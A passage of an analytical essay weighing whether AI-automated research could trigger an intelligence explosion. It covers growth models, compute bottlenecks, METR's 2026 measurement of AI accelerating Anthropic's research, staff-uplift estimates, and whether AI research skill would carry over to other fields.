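- δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes the percentage growth of A fall over time. Now suppose AI can do all the research as well as people can. More efficient software lets the same chips run more copies of the AI, so research labour becomes C × A, where C is the compute a company gives to its AI researchers. Substituting this for L gives:

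dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Growth accelerates if the exponent on A is above one, which happens when λ is larger than β. The returns parameter, r = λ/β, expresses this as a single number. When software and research effort both grow steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. (Ord uses r for the whole exponent, which passes one at the same point.)

Here are three invented cases, all with λ at 0.6, fixed compute and a first doubling that takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before it.

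| β | r | First doubling | Fifth | Tenth | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 6 months | 2.6 years | 21 years | 61 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.3 | 2 | 6 months | 2.6 months | 4 weeks | 2.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. In the bottom row, each doubling is so much faster than the last that infinitely many would fit into 2.7 years, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this literally, because some limit would intervene first, but the equation could still describe much of the growth before then. It may even underestimate the speedup, because it assumes that progress makes AI researchers more efficient to run but not smarter.

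### Whether the returns are high enough

The philosopher David Thorstad finds this kind of growth implausible. In "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2024), he disputes the philosopher David Chalmers's assumption that an increase in a system's intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in its ability to design intelligent systems. This is roughly equivalent to assuming that r is one or more. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find, that bottlenecks hold back a process with many parts, and that hardware faces physical limits. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess.

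The chess example depends on the scale used to measure progress. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad's argument about ideas is stronger and has good evidence behind it. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. They also found falling research productivity in other industries, including agriculture.

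This shows that β is above zero for chips, but it doesn't show that r is below one. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, over the roughly four decades that Bloom's team studied. Density doubled about every two years, or about 20 times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with nearly five doublings of density, so r is almost 5 in the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find. Chip density still can't shoot up overnight, because someone has to build a factory before a better design can be made.

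Software has no such delay, and the research group Forethought bases its case on this. Its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers AI that can run the entire development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing the finished system. Sceptics usually object that hardware would hold such a system back. Forethought replies that software can keep improving on the chips a company already owns, and that returns may well be high enough for progress to keep accelerating. A later model by Forethought's Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden gives a roughly 60 per cent chance that fully automated research would compress three years of progress into one. The Korea Times notes that even they assume returns fall as software approaches its limits.

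Estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a value of one, because efficiency has roughly tripled each year and so have staff and computing power for experiments. But they list other estimates of efficiency growth, from 1.5 times a year for pre-training small models to 10 times a year for the whole development process. If research effort still triples each year, r would be ln(1.5)/ln(3), or about 0.4, at the low end and ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1, at the high end. These values are close to those in the top and bottom rows of the table above.

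According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also estimated a model of the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but, as with chips, doesn't rule one out.

λ is just as uncertain. If λ is 0.6, a thousand times as many agents speed research up 63-fold, and if it is 0.3, only 8-fold. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* expects more repetition and waste as companies add agents. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues from experiments that large groups of agents solve problems faster but add little ability to solve harder ones. The 10,000 agents that produced the Navier–Stokes proof are an awkward case for him, although nobody has published what a hundred agents would have achieved with the same model.

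### Amdahl's law

These results assume that AI does all of the research. If people still have to do part of it, a rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law limits the gain:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how much faster it gets. Suppose a research project needs 80 days of coding and analysis and 20 days of decisions that only people can make. If AI does the coding and analysis ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days instead of 100, making it 3.6 times as fast. Even if the coding and analysis took no time, the 20 days of decisions would remain, so the project could be at most five times as fast. That limit rises to 20 times if AI can speed up 95 per cent of the work, and to 100 times if it can speed up 99 per cent.

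The same logic applies to the software that researchers are trying to improve. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that must run two processes, and its total compute is the sum of what each uses. If each uses half the compute and AI can improve only one of them, efficiency can at most double, so progress would speed up and then stall.

New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a similar result by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones for whole economies. Automating invention leads to runaway growth only if the automation is complete. If humans still do some of the tasks, and those tasks are important enough, growth stays steady.

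Amdahl's law limits one generation of AI much more tightly than a series of them, because p can rise from one generation to the next. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this in a growth model, in which better technology makes AI researchers cheaper to run and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Each time that share halves, the maximum speed-up doubles. The law also assumes that researchers keep doing tasks in the same proportions. When coding takes almost no time, they may use more code and fewer of the slow steps, so the speed-up also depends on how far one input can replace another.

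### Whether experiments would hold research back

A sudden abundance of automated researchers wouldn't bring any more chips for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard production function to examine the problem:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the effective research effort, K the experimental compute and L the labour. The weight γ sets how much compute counts. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. At exactly one, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). With γ at 0.5 and compute fixed, extra labour multiplies research effort as follows:

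| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |

When σ is below one, compute and labour are complements, and the fixed input caps how much research can be done. Whitfill and Wu show that software alone could then explode only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which they consider fairly implausible. When σ is above one, compute and labour are substitutes, and the condition for an explosion is again that λ exceeds β.

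A ceiling can still be very high. At a σ of 0.9, labour and compute are complements, but the limit in this example is 512 times the original effort, compared with 2 times at a σ of 0.5. Such a process can't explode, but it could still transform AI before it stopped.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ by studying OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to staff. The companies responded by using far more of it per employee, which suggests that compute can substitute for people, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. A second version of their model counts experiments near the scale of the leading models instead of raw compute. Those models grew so quickly that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable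 from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. A constant error in this ratio would not affect σ, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second.

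Which version is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. These can be very informative, since OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss from smaller models. But the largest efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues found appear only at large scale, where experiments are expensive. Automated researchers who were better than people at extrapolating from small models would learn more with the same chips. Data from before 2025 could not capture this form of substitution.

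### How fast the loop can turn

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each gain in efficiency helped with research immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time, and shows that a singularity is impossible unless the delay shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

He illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, proposed in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of doubling computer speeds, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings occur within four years. But if every doubling takes at least three months, only finitely many can occur in any finite period, and the model no longer produces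 a singularity.

An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Improving pre-training takes months, and developing a successor to today's chipmaking machines could take decades. He thinks growth will probably accelerate while machines replace slower human steps, then settle into a very fast but steady exponential, and then plateau. If each generation took three months and made software 1.5 times as efficient, efficiency would grow about fivefold a year.

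The scenario would therefore be little safer or slower without a singularity. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would still bring a decade of ordinary progress every year.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop's current strength with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They ask how much one extra point on the index has to increase research effort for the loop to keep itself going without more people or chips. It works like this:

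1. A new model scores one point higher and raises research effort by 15 per cent.
2. With r at one, software efficiency also ends up about 15 per cent higher.
3. In Epoch's data, the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of effective compute, so the gain in efficiency adds 0.15 × 6.5, or about one point.

Each point then produces the next. Below 15 per cent, the gains shrink with every turn.

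Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI was not clearly making engineers more productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9 per cent per point. For the loop to sustain itself, the gain over those 16 points would have had to be almost twelvefold. Cunningham's team think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

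Even a loop this weak would more than double the effect of every improvement that comes from outside it. At 9 per cent, each point brings 0.56 of another point, which brings 0.56 of that again, for a total of 2.3 points. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is therefore compatible with a loop that would die down if the company stopped adding people and chips.

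The verdict is less secure than it looks from the gap between 9 and 15 per cent. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, with the same growth in effort, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimated for the loop. That estimate is also an average over 16 points, so it could hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, each would have been worth 17 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the loop is strengthening, and cite OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. But if the true gain was only twofold, each point was worth about 4 per cent and the loop is weaker than estimated.

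The calculation also leaves out the effect of revenue. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, which are used to make better models. This loop is slower than the research loop, but it is already running, and the two together could cross the threshold before the research loop would alone.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, is more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. One of his reasons is that AI can do little research alone. At OpenAI, agents succeeded without help on only 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and fully autonomous research would require completing many tasks in sequence, some of them weeks or months long. Anthropic's chart showed Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completing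 none autonomously. Naam also argues that returns diminish at every step, both when greater ability speeds up research and when faster research improves models, and that they would still diminish if AI did all the work. He expects autonomous self-improvement eventually, but doubts that it would run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

His evidence about short tasks is relevant to when AI will automate research, but not much to how progress would behave afterwards. The argument from diminishing returns is relevant to that, but it holds only if r is low, and estimates of r for AI software vary too widely to show that it is. His figure also implies that the loop has little effect today. If one-fifth to one-tenth of the necessary strength means that each point of progress produces another 0.1 to 0.2 points, the loop speeds progress up by only 11 to 25 per cent. METR's November estimate,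 if it is right, suggests a stronger loop.

Crossing the threshold might not be obvious at the time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold of one from a different model, and finds that a loop just above it looks much like ordinary acceleration at first, especially if feedback is delayed. Rapid progress can also come from outside the loop, such as when a company buys more chips. Ord adds that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from returns measured over a limited period, because the returns may change later. He suggests that companies report how long each generation takes, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

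## Measurements of AI speeding up research inside the companies

Cunningham's team estimated the loop's strength from what Anthropic's engineers said about their own productivity. METR had much better access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key employees to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. On 5 November they reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup.

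### What METR saw and what it could publish

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, and spending on AI agents. It refused a few requests, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR takes no payment for this kind of work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

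In return, Anthropic could black out anything that was not already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the removals by saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would hand other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. Most, but not all, of the people who worked on the project agreed with its conclusion.

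The main evidence that outsiders can examine is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), so one year brought roughly as much benchmark progress as the previous two. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and it makes the claim only for well-specified tasks.

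Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. METR is much surer that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but don't explain why it has lasted. The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them and does not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, though they saw early signs of this changing.

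METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute and data that might stop progress within 12 months, and found no evidence of a significant one. But its view changed several times as more information arrived, and it isn't confident in the result. Anthropic redacted this analysis too, so outsiders can't tell whether METR found plenty of room for growth or just failed to find a limit. OpenAI, however, warned in September that the supply of chips may increasingly determine how fast its researchers can run experiments, even though each of them was running more than ever, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

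### Whether the pace really doubled

METR repeated the AECI analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out. Almost every version showed progress at about twice the old pace, so the choice of method probably didn't produce the result. But the steeper trend could have other explanations.

Ord's explanation is that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for this, he gets a speed-up of 1.4. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Anthropic had put its earlier trend at 13.6 points a year and found Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. At 1.9 times the old rate, the gain would be 25.8 points a year. Subtracting the 5.8 points leaves 20, or about 1.5 times the old rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had also suggested a larger training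 run, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. He also thought that the jump might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have caught up with its rivals.

As Mowshowitz points out, the public models alone are compatible with one step up at Mythos and no other change in pace, but METR's data from three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, make a single jump less likely. Including those models also raised the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5 to METR's 1.9. If training compute grew at its usual rate over the whole period, an unusually large run could have made some progress come earlier, but it can't explain why progress continued. Ord's correction still seems reasonable for part of the gain, and 1.4 is within METR's broader range.

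Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic let it publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. That may well be true, but it cannot persuade anyone who does not already trust METR. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which helps its credibility.

The comparison with Anthropic's own past may also overstate the acceleration. METR says the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and the acceleration looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other companies'. OpenAI tracks leading models with an internal version of Epoch's index, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* puts their improvement at 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's own figure since late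 2024 is 14. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but OpenAI's is 17 per cent higher, far less than a doubling, even though its researchers also use agents heavily.

Like Epoch's index, AECI consists mostly of checkable tasks, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. But METR also warns that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where growth in scores has not sped up much although AI has begun to solve Millennium Prize Problems.

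### How Anthropic's own account changed

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In April, the company said it was "well short" of a sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. In its August risk report, it said progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR later calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures and said the public version of the report understated the acceleration. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, the company estimated a factor of at least 1.5.

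On 2 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon reach the threshold. Eight days later it told them to treat the threshold as already met, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Cotra had already concluded that the threshold was met from her METR colleagues' report. The filing only weakly confirms METR's number, however, because Anthropic based the filing partly on forecasts for unfinished models. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) adds that Anthropic's data on its own progress arrive late, so the company might notice a sharp acceleration only after it had happened.

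Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", with people supervising. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from this that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of data is very little for such a forecast, especially if Claude took over the easiest tasks first.

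The index is also a poor measure of speed. If people used to do all of that 26 per cent themselves and now spend no time on it, then by Amdahl's law they work at most 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from the work that people and Claude do together, and Anthropic's researchers say most of the help comes from that work.

### From faster staff to faster progress

"Uplift" can mean several things. An engineer who uses AI to build a chart in one hour instead of ten may report a tenfold gain, although she would never have made the chart without AI. Ryan Greenblatt prefers a stricter measure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He defines uplift as how many times faster the whole staff would have to do everything, including thinking and meetings, for the company to be indifferent between that speedup and keeping AI. Such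 a speedup is worth much more than the same multiple of staff, because extra people duplicate each other's work and need managing.

Greenblatt then converts this staff speed-up into the overall pace of progress:

research pace = (staff speed)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

overall pace = 2/3 × research pace + 1/3

Both inputs are multiples of their normal level. The final third is the progress that comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect. If staff become four times as fast and experimental compute stays on trend, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast, and overall progress about 1.8 times. The exponents are guesses, and he considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for staff, with compute making up the rest:

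| Staff speed-up | Overall pace | Range for other exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| 4 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 to 2.1 |
| 7 times | 2.3 times | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| 12 times | 2.9 times | 1.7 to 4.1 |

For AI alone to account for a pace of about 1.8, as METR guesses, staff would therefore have to be roughly four times as fast. The speed-up would have to be rather larger if the comparison is with no AI at all, since Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI before October 2025. After Mythos Preview came out in April, Greenblatt's estimate was 1.55, and he called a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. He has since said that he was seriously wrong about how much AI would speed up progress in 2026.

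Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated a speed-up of about 12 times from the best internal model, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the speed-up really were twelvefold, progress would be 2.9 times as fast under Greenblatt's central values, slightly above the top of METR's interval for AECI.

METR itself treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions, and cited its own research showing that people estimate such gains badly.

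### What can be learned from counting code

According to records of merged code, which don't depend on anyone's impressions, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, speaking for himself and not for METR, assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has not helped with the other half. In the simplest model, AI then speeds up staff by the square root of the increase in code, or about 2.8 times.

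This estimate hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other research work. If extra code is a poor replacement, researchers spend less time coding and more on everything else, so they must have become extremely fast at coding to produce eight times as much. If it is a good replacement, they spend nearly all their time coding and need a smaller speedup to produce the same amount. The two effects almost cancel out at an eightfold increase.

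The same method can be applied to the other quarters for which there are figures, with Greenblatt's formula supplying the last column:

| Quarter | Code per person, compared with earlier years | Staff speed-up | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Spring 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.5 times |
| Summer 2026 | over 45 times | 6.7 times | 2.2 times |

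The top row is consistent with METR's view that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. The bottom row is hard to believe. It comes from Anthropic's filing to investors, which counts engineers and uses only 2024 as its baseline, but these differences are too small to explain a more than fivefold rise in one quarter. It is more likely that the amount of code stopped being a useful measure of research than that researchers became more than twice as fast between spring and summer, because code that takes almost no effort to write is worth writing even for trivial purposes.

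Kwa was already worried about this when the figure was eight times. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for each task when they could use AI, though that number is very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in the spring was about 4.4 times, and a fuller version of his model puts the staff speed-up at 1.8 to 2.1 times. Some of the extra code may also be barely useful, such as a diagram of a project that nobody would have drawn by hand. His central estimate of the speed-up is about 2.5 times, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it.

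More attempts also don't guarantee more discoveries. A commenter on Kwa's post says that AI lets their team test more product ideas at lower cost, but that the team finds good ones about as often as before. One of Anthropic's researchers told METR the opposite, saying that promising directions emerge because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Both may be right, because trying many ideas works when a quick experiment can separate good ones from bad, but helps much less when the real test is a large training run or a year of sales.

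### What researchers would give up to keep AI

Tadepalli tested METR's conclusion against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but the test convinced him. Later in November he changed his mind about how much of the acceleration AI had caused. His earlier calculation had assumed that staff were seven times as fast, which he came to consider absurd even though it was more cautious than the figure of 12 in the polls.

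Under Greenblatt's formula, if AI makes staff seven times as fast, research goes 7^0.55, or 2.9, times as fast. Cutting a company's experimental compute to 9 per cent of its present level would slow research by the same factor. If a team's speed rises with the square root of its size, a sevenfold speed-up is equivalent to having 49 times as many people. On these assumptions, Anthropic should prefer losing 91 per cent of its experimental compute, or 98 per cent of its researchers, to losing its best models. Tadepalli suspects that the company's researchers would reject both trades.

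OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff about trades of this kind. To keep the best coding agents for three months, the median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. The same assumptions turn these answers into staff speed-ups:

- For compute, (1/0.7)^(0.45/0.55) ≈ 1.34
- For headcount, √(1/0.6) ≈ 1.29

The two answers agree closely, which is reassuring because the survey asked about hypothetical trades. A staff speed-up of 1.3 makes overall progress only about 10 per cent faster. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be slightly higher. He thinks asking for a multiple encourages large answers, since few people who say they are 12 times as productive would say they are 1,100 per cent more productive. He admits he could have made the same mistake. He wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours instead of a full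 working week, a fivefold gain, but he doesn't work that much faster in general.

The survey counts against METR less than it first appears to. Tadepalli explains that it compared newer agents with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, rather than with working without AI, so the answers measure only what agents have added since then. If GPT-5.2 had already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the full speed-up over working without AI would be about 2 times. That is still far from 7, but the polls at Anthropic measured a different quantity. However, GPT-5.2 is close to the right baseline for explaining why progress has sped up since late 2025, so the survey does count against AI having played a large role in the acceleration at OpenAI.

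The survey predicts progress about 10 per cent faster than before, and OpenAI's index shows a similar gain of 17 per cent. The disagreement is therefore partly between companies. Anthropic may have learned to get far more research out of its models than OpenAI has, or METR may have credited AI with gains that had other causes. OpenAI certainly treats its agents as valuable. In October, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at public prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. This usage shows that the agents are worth having, but it doesn't measure how much they speed up the whole company.

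### Google DeepMind and the missing figure for compute

Tadepalli takes Google DeepMind's recovery as evidence that AI uplift does not yet decide which company leads. In the spring of 2026, he thought the company was out of the race. If better internal models gave companies a decisive advantage in research, it should have fallen further behind. Instead, by November its new Gemini models, Carbon and Neon, were doing extremely well on benchmarks, although its published results on research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic.

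This is a good argument against the idea that the first company with strong AI researchers will get far ahead of the others. It is weaker evidence on whether AI speeds up research, because DeepMind's researchers use AI too, and following others is usually easier than going first. Tadepalli also acknowledges that a gap may remain between the companies' unreleased models.

His point about experimental compute is more serious. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the compute researchers use for experiments. Rodriguez's summary, that METR ruled out "more computing power", is therefore too broad. Inputs matter here because ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, as Garicano and Imas estimated. METR similarly says that an acceleration without faster growth in training compute would require remarkable growth in something else.

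If experimental compute were twice its trend level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast on Greenblatt's formula, even with no help from AI. To explain METR's figure of 1.9 times the usual pace, AI would then have to make staff 2.7 times as fast, rather than the 4.7 times required with compute on trend. The lower number is close to Kwa's estimate for the spring. Cotra's calculation and Tadepalli's first one both assumed that experimental compute had stayed on trend.

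Tadepalli doesn't know how much compute Anthropic used for experiments, but he infers that it must have grown faster than before, because a company whose researchers suddenly get more done with each chip should give them more chips. METR had access to some of the company's compute data and still attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. It may have had good reasons, but Anthropic redacted them. Tadepalli and METR may also partly be counting the same thing differently. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips only because AI allowed them to use more, then AI caused that part of the acceleration too.

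The distinction matters more for the future than for the past, because better models can keep making researchers faster, while a company can move only so many chips from other uses to experiments before it has to buy more. Anthropic could do much to settle the argument by publishing how fast its experimental compute has grown since 2024, though McCandlish may want to keep that from competitors.

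## From automated AI research to superiority in every field

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, that shows its effect on only one kind of work. The superintelligence scenario also requires AI to surpass the best doctors, managers and negotiators soon after it surpasses the best AI researchers, and then to change the world quickly. The evidence on both points is indirect because nobody has built a superhuman AI researcher yet.

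### Whether skill at AI research carries over

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) sets out milestones from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. One is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), a system that is better than people at AI research and can do all of it without them. A later one is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches or exceeds top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Tadepalli points out that in the model, the jump from SAR to TED-AI is one more achievement of AI research, so any sign of faster AI research also counts as a sign that superintelligence is near. People who think superintelligence is far off usually reject that link.

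METR's report on Anthropic should still move their forecasts a little. Suppose it raises two readers' estimates of the chance of a SAR by a given date from 20 to 50 per cent. The first thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that TED-AI would follow quickly, so her forecast of TED-AI rises from 16 to 40 per cent. The second puts that chance at 10 per cent, so his forecast rises from 2 to 5 per cent. The gap between their forecasts grows from 14 to 35 percentage points, even though both accepted the same evidence.

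How long the step takes depends partly on why AI research can be automated. Erdil (2025) argues in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that automating AI research should not be much easier than automating remote work in general, because a researcher's job is full of messy details that coding tests leave out. If he is right, a SAR will arrive late, but it will already have most of the judgment that other office jobs require, and TED-AI could follow soon. If instead AI research is unusually easy to automate because experiments give quick, measurable results, a SAR could arrive early and still be a poor manager.

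### Fields without quick feedback

The lack of a quick check is the only obstacle anyone has quantified. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimates that models' 50 per cent time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify than on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be four times longer. A twentyfold difference is 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months of progress at one doubling every four months. But even METR's tasks are scored by a program. Nobody has a comparable estimate for work such as running a hospital ward, where the gap could be far larger.

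Other fields also lack data. An AI company can generate a million programming problems overnight. To collect a million surgical decisions with their results, it would need hospitals and patients to cooperate, and the records would still omit much of what a surgeon knows. Similarly, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that language models lack the tacit knowledge of how things tend to go that people acquire by living. He now thinks this matters less than he once did, because people often rely on judgment when a full analysis would take too long, and AI can do the full analysis. His argument is convincing for forecasting, where the past is well documented, but less so for skills that nobody has written down.

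Experiments can be slow too. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in The Korea Times that intelligence achieves most where feedback is fast and clear, and that curing cancer requires experiments on living systems that take years to respond. Suppose a trial takes eight years and one drug in ten works. If an AI chose drugs so well that one in two worked, the same number of trials would produce five times as many cures, but the first would still take eight years. Even Amodei, who thinks AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, notes that particle physicists have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them.

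Human experts have to wait for the same trials, however. An AI that diagnosed patients and chose treatments better than any doctor would surpass the experts in medicine, even if it found no new cures for a decade. Slow experiments are therefore a better argument against a sudden transformation of the world than against superintelligence. They would delay superintelligence only if AI had to learn from its own slow trials how to surpass the experts.

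The usual reply to all these obstacles is that automated researchers could invent a method that learns as well as people do, which is the argument that changed Patel's mind. A surgeon becomes an expert after a few thousand operations at most, so that much experience must be enough for a good learner. If the method could also pool the experience of 1,000 doctors, it would take in ten years' worth of practice in under four days. It would still have to wait to find out which patients recovered, so pooling would help far more with stitching a wound than with choosing between cancer treatments, or between business strategies that take five years to show results. The argument is a good reason to think that AI could surpass experts in every field, but not to expect this within months of the first SAR, because nobody has found the method yet.

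### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that even very capable AI would change the world quickly. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their joint paper, divides the spread of a technology into stages:

| Stage | What it produces | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Methods and capabilities | Large language models |
| Innovation | Products and applications | An AI code editor |
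| Early adoption | First uses | Individuals making simple apps |
| Adaptation | New ways of living and working | Extreme personalisation |

Different things limit the speed of each stage. A capable model may be too unreliable to sell as a product, and a good product may be useless to a company that has not reorganised around it. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, for example, gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Narayanan sees a similar delay with AI. About 40 per cent of US adults were using generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

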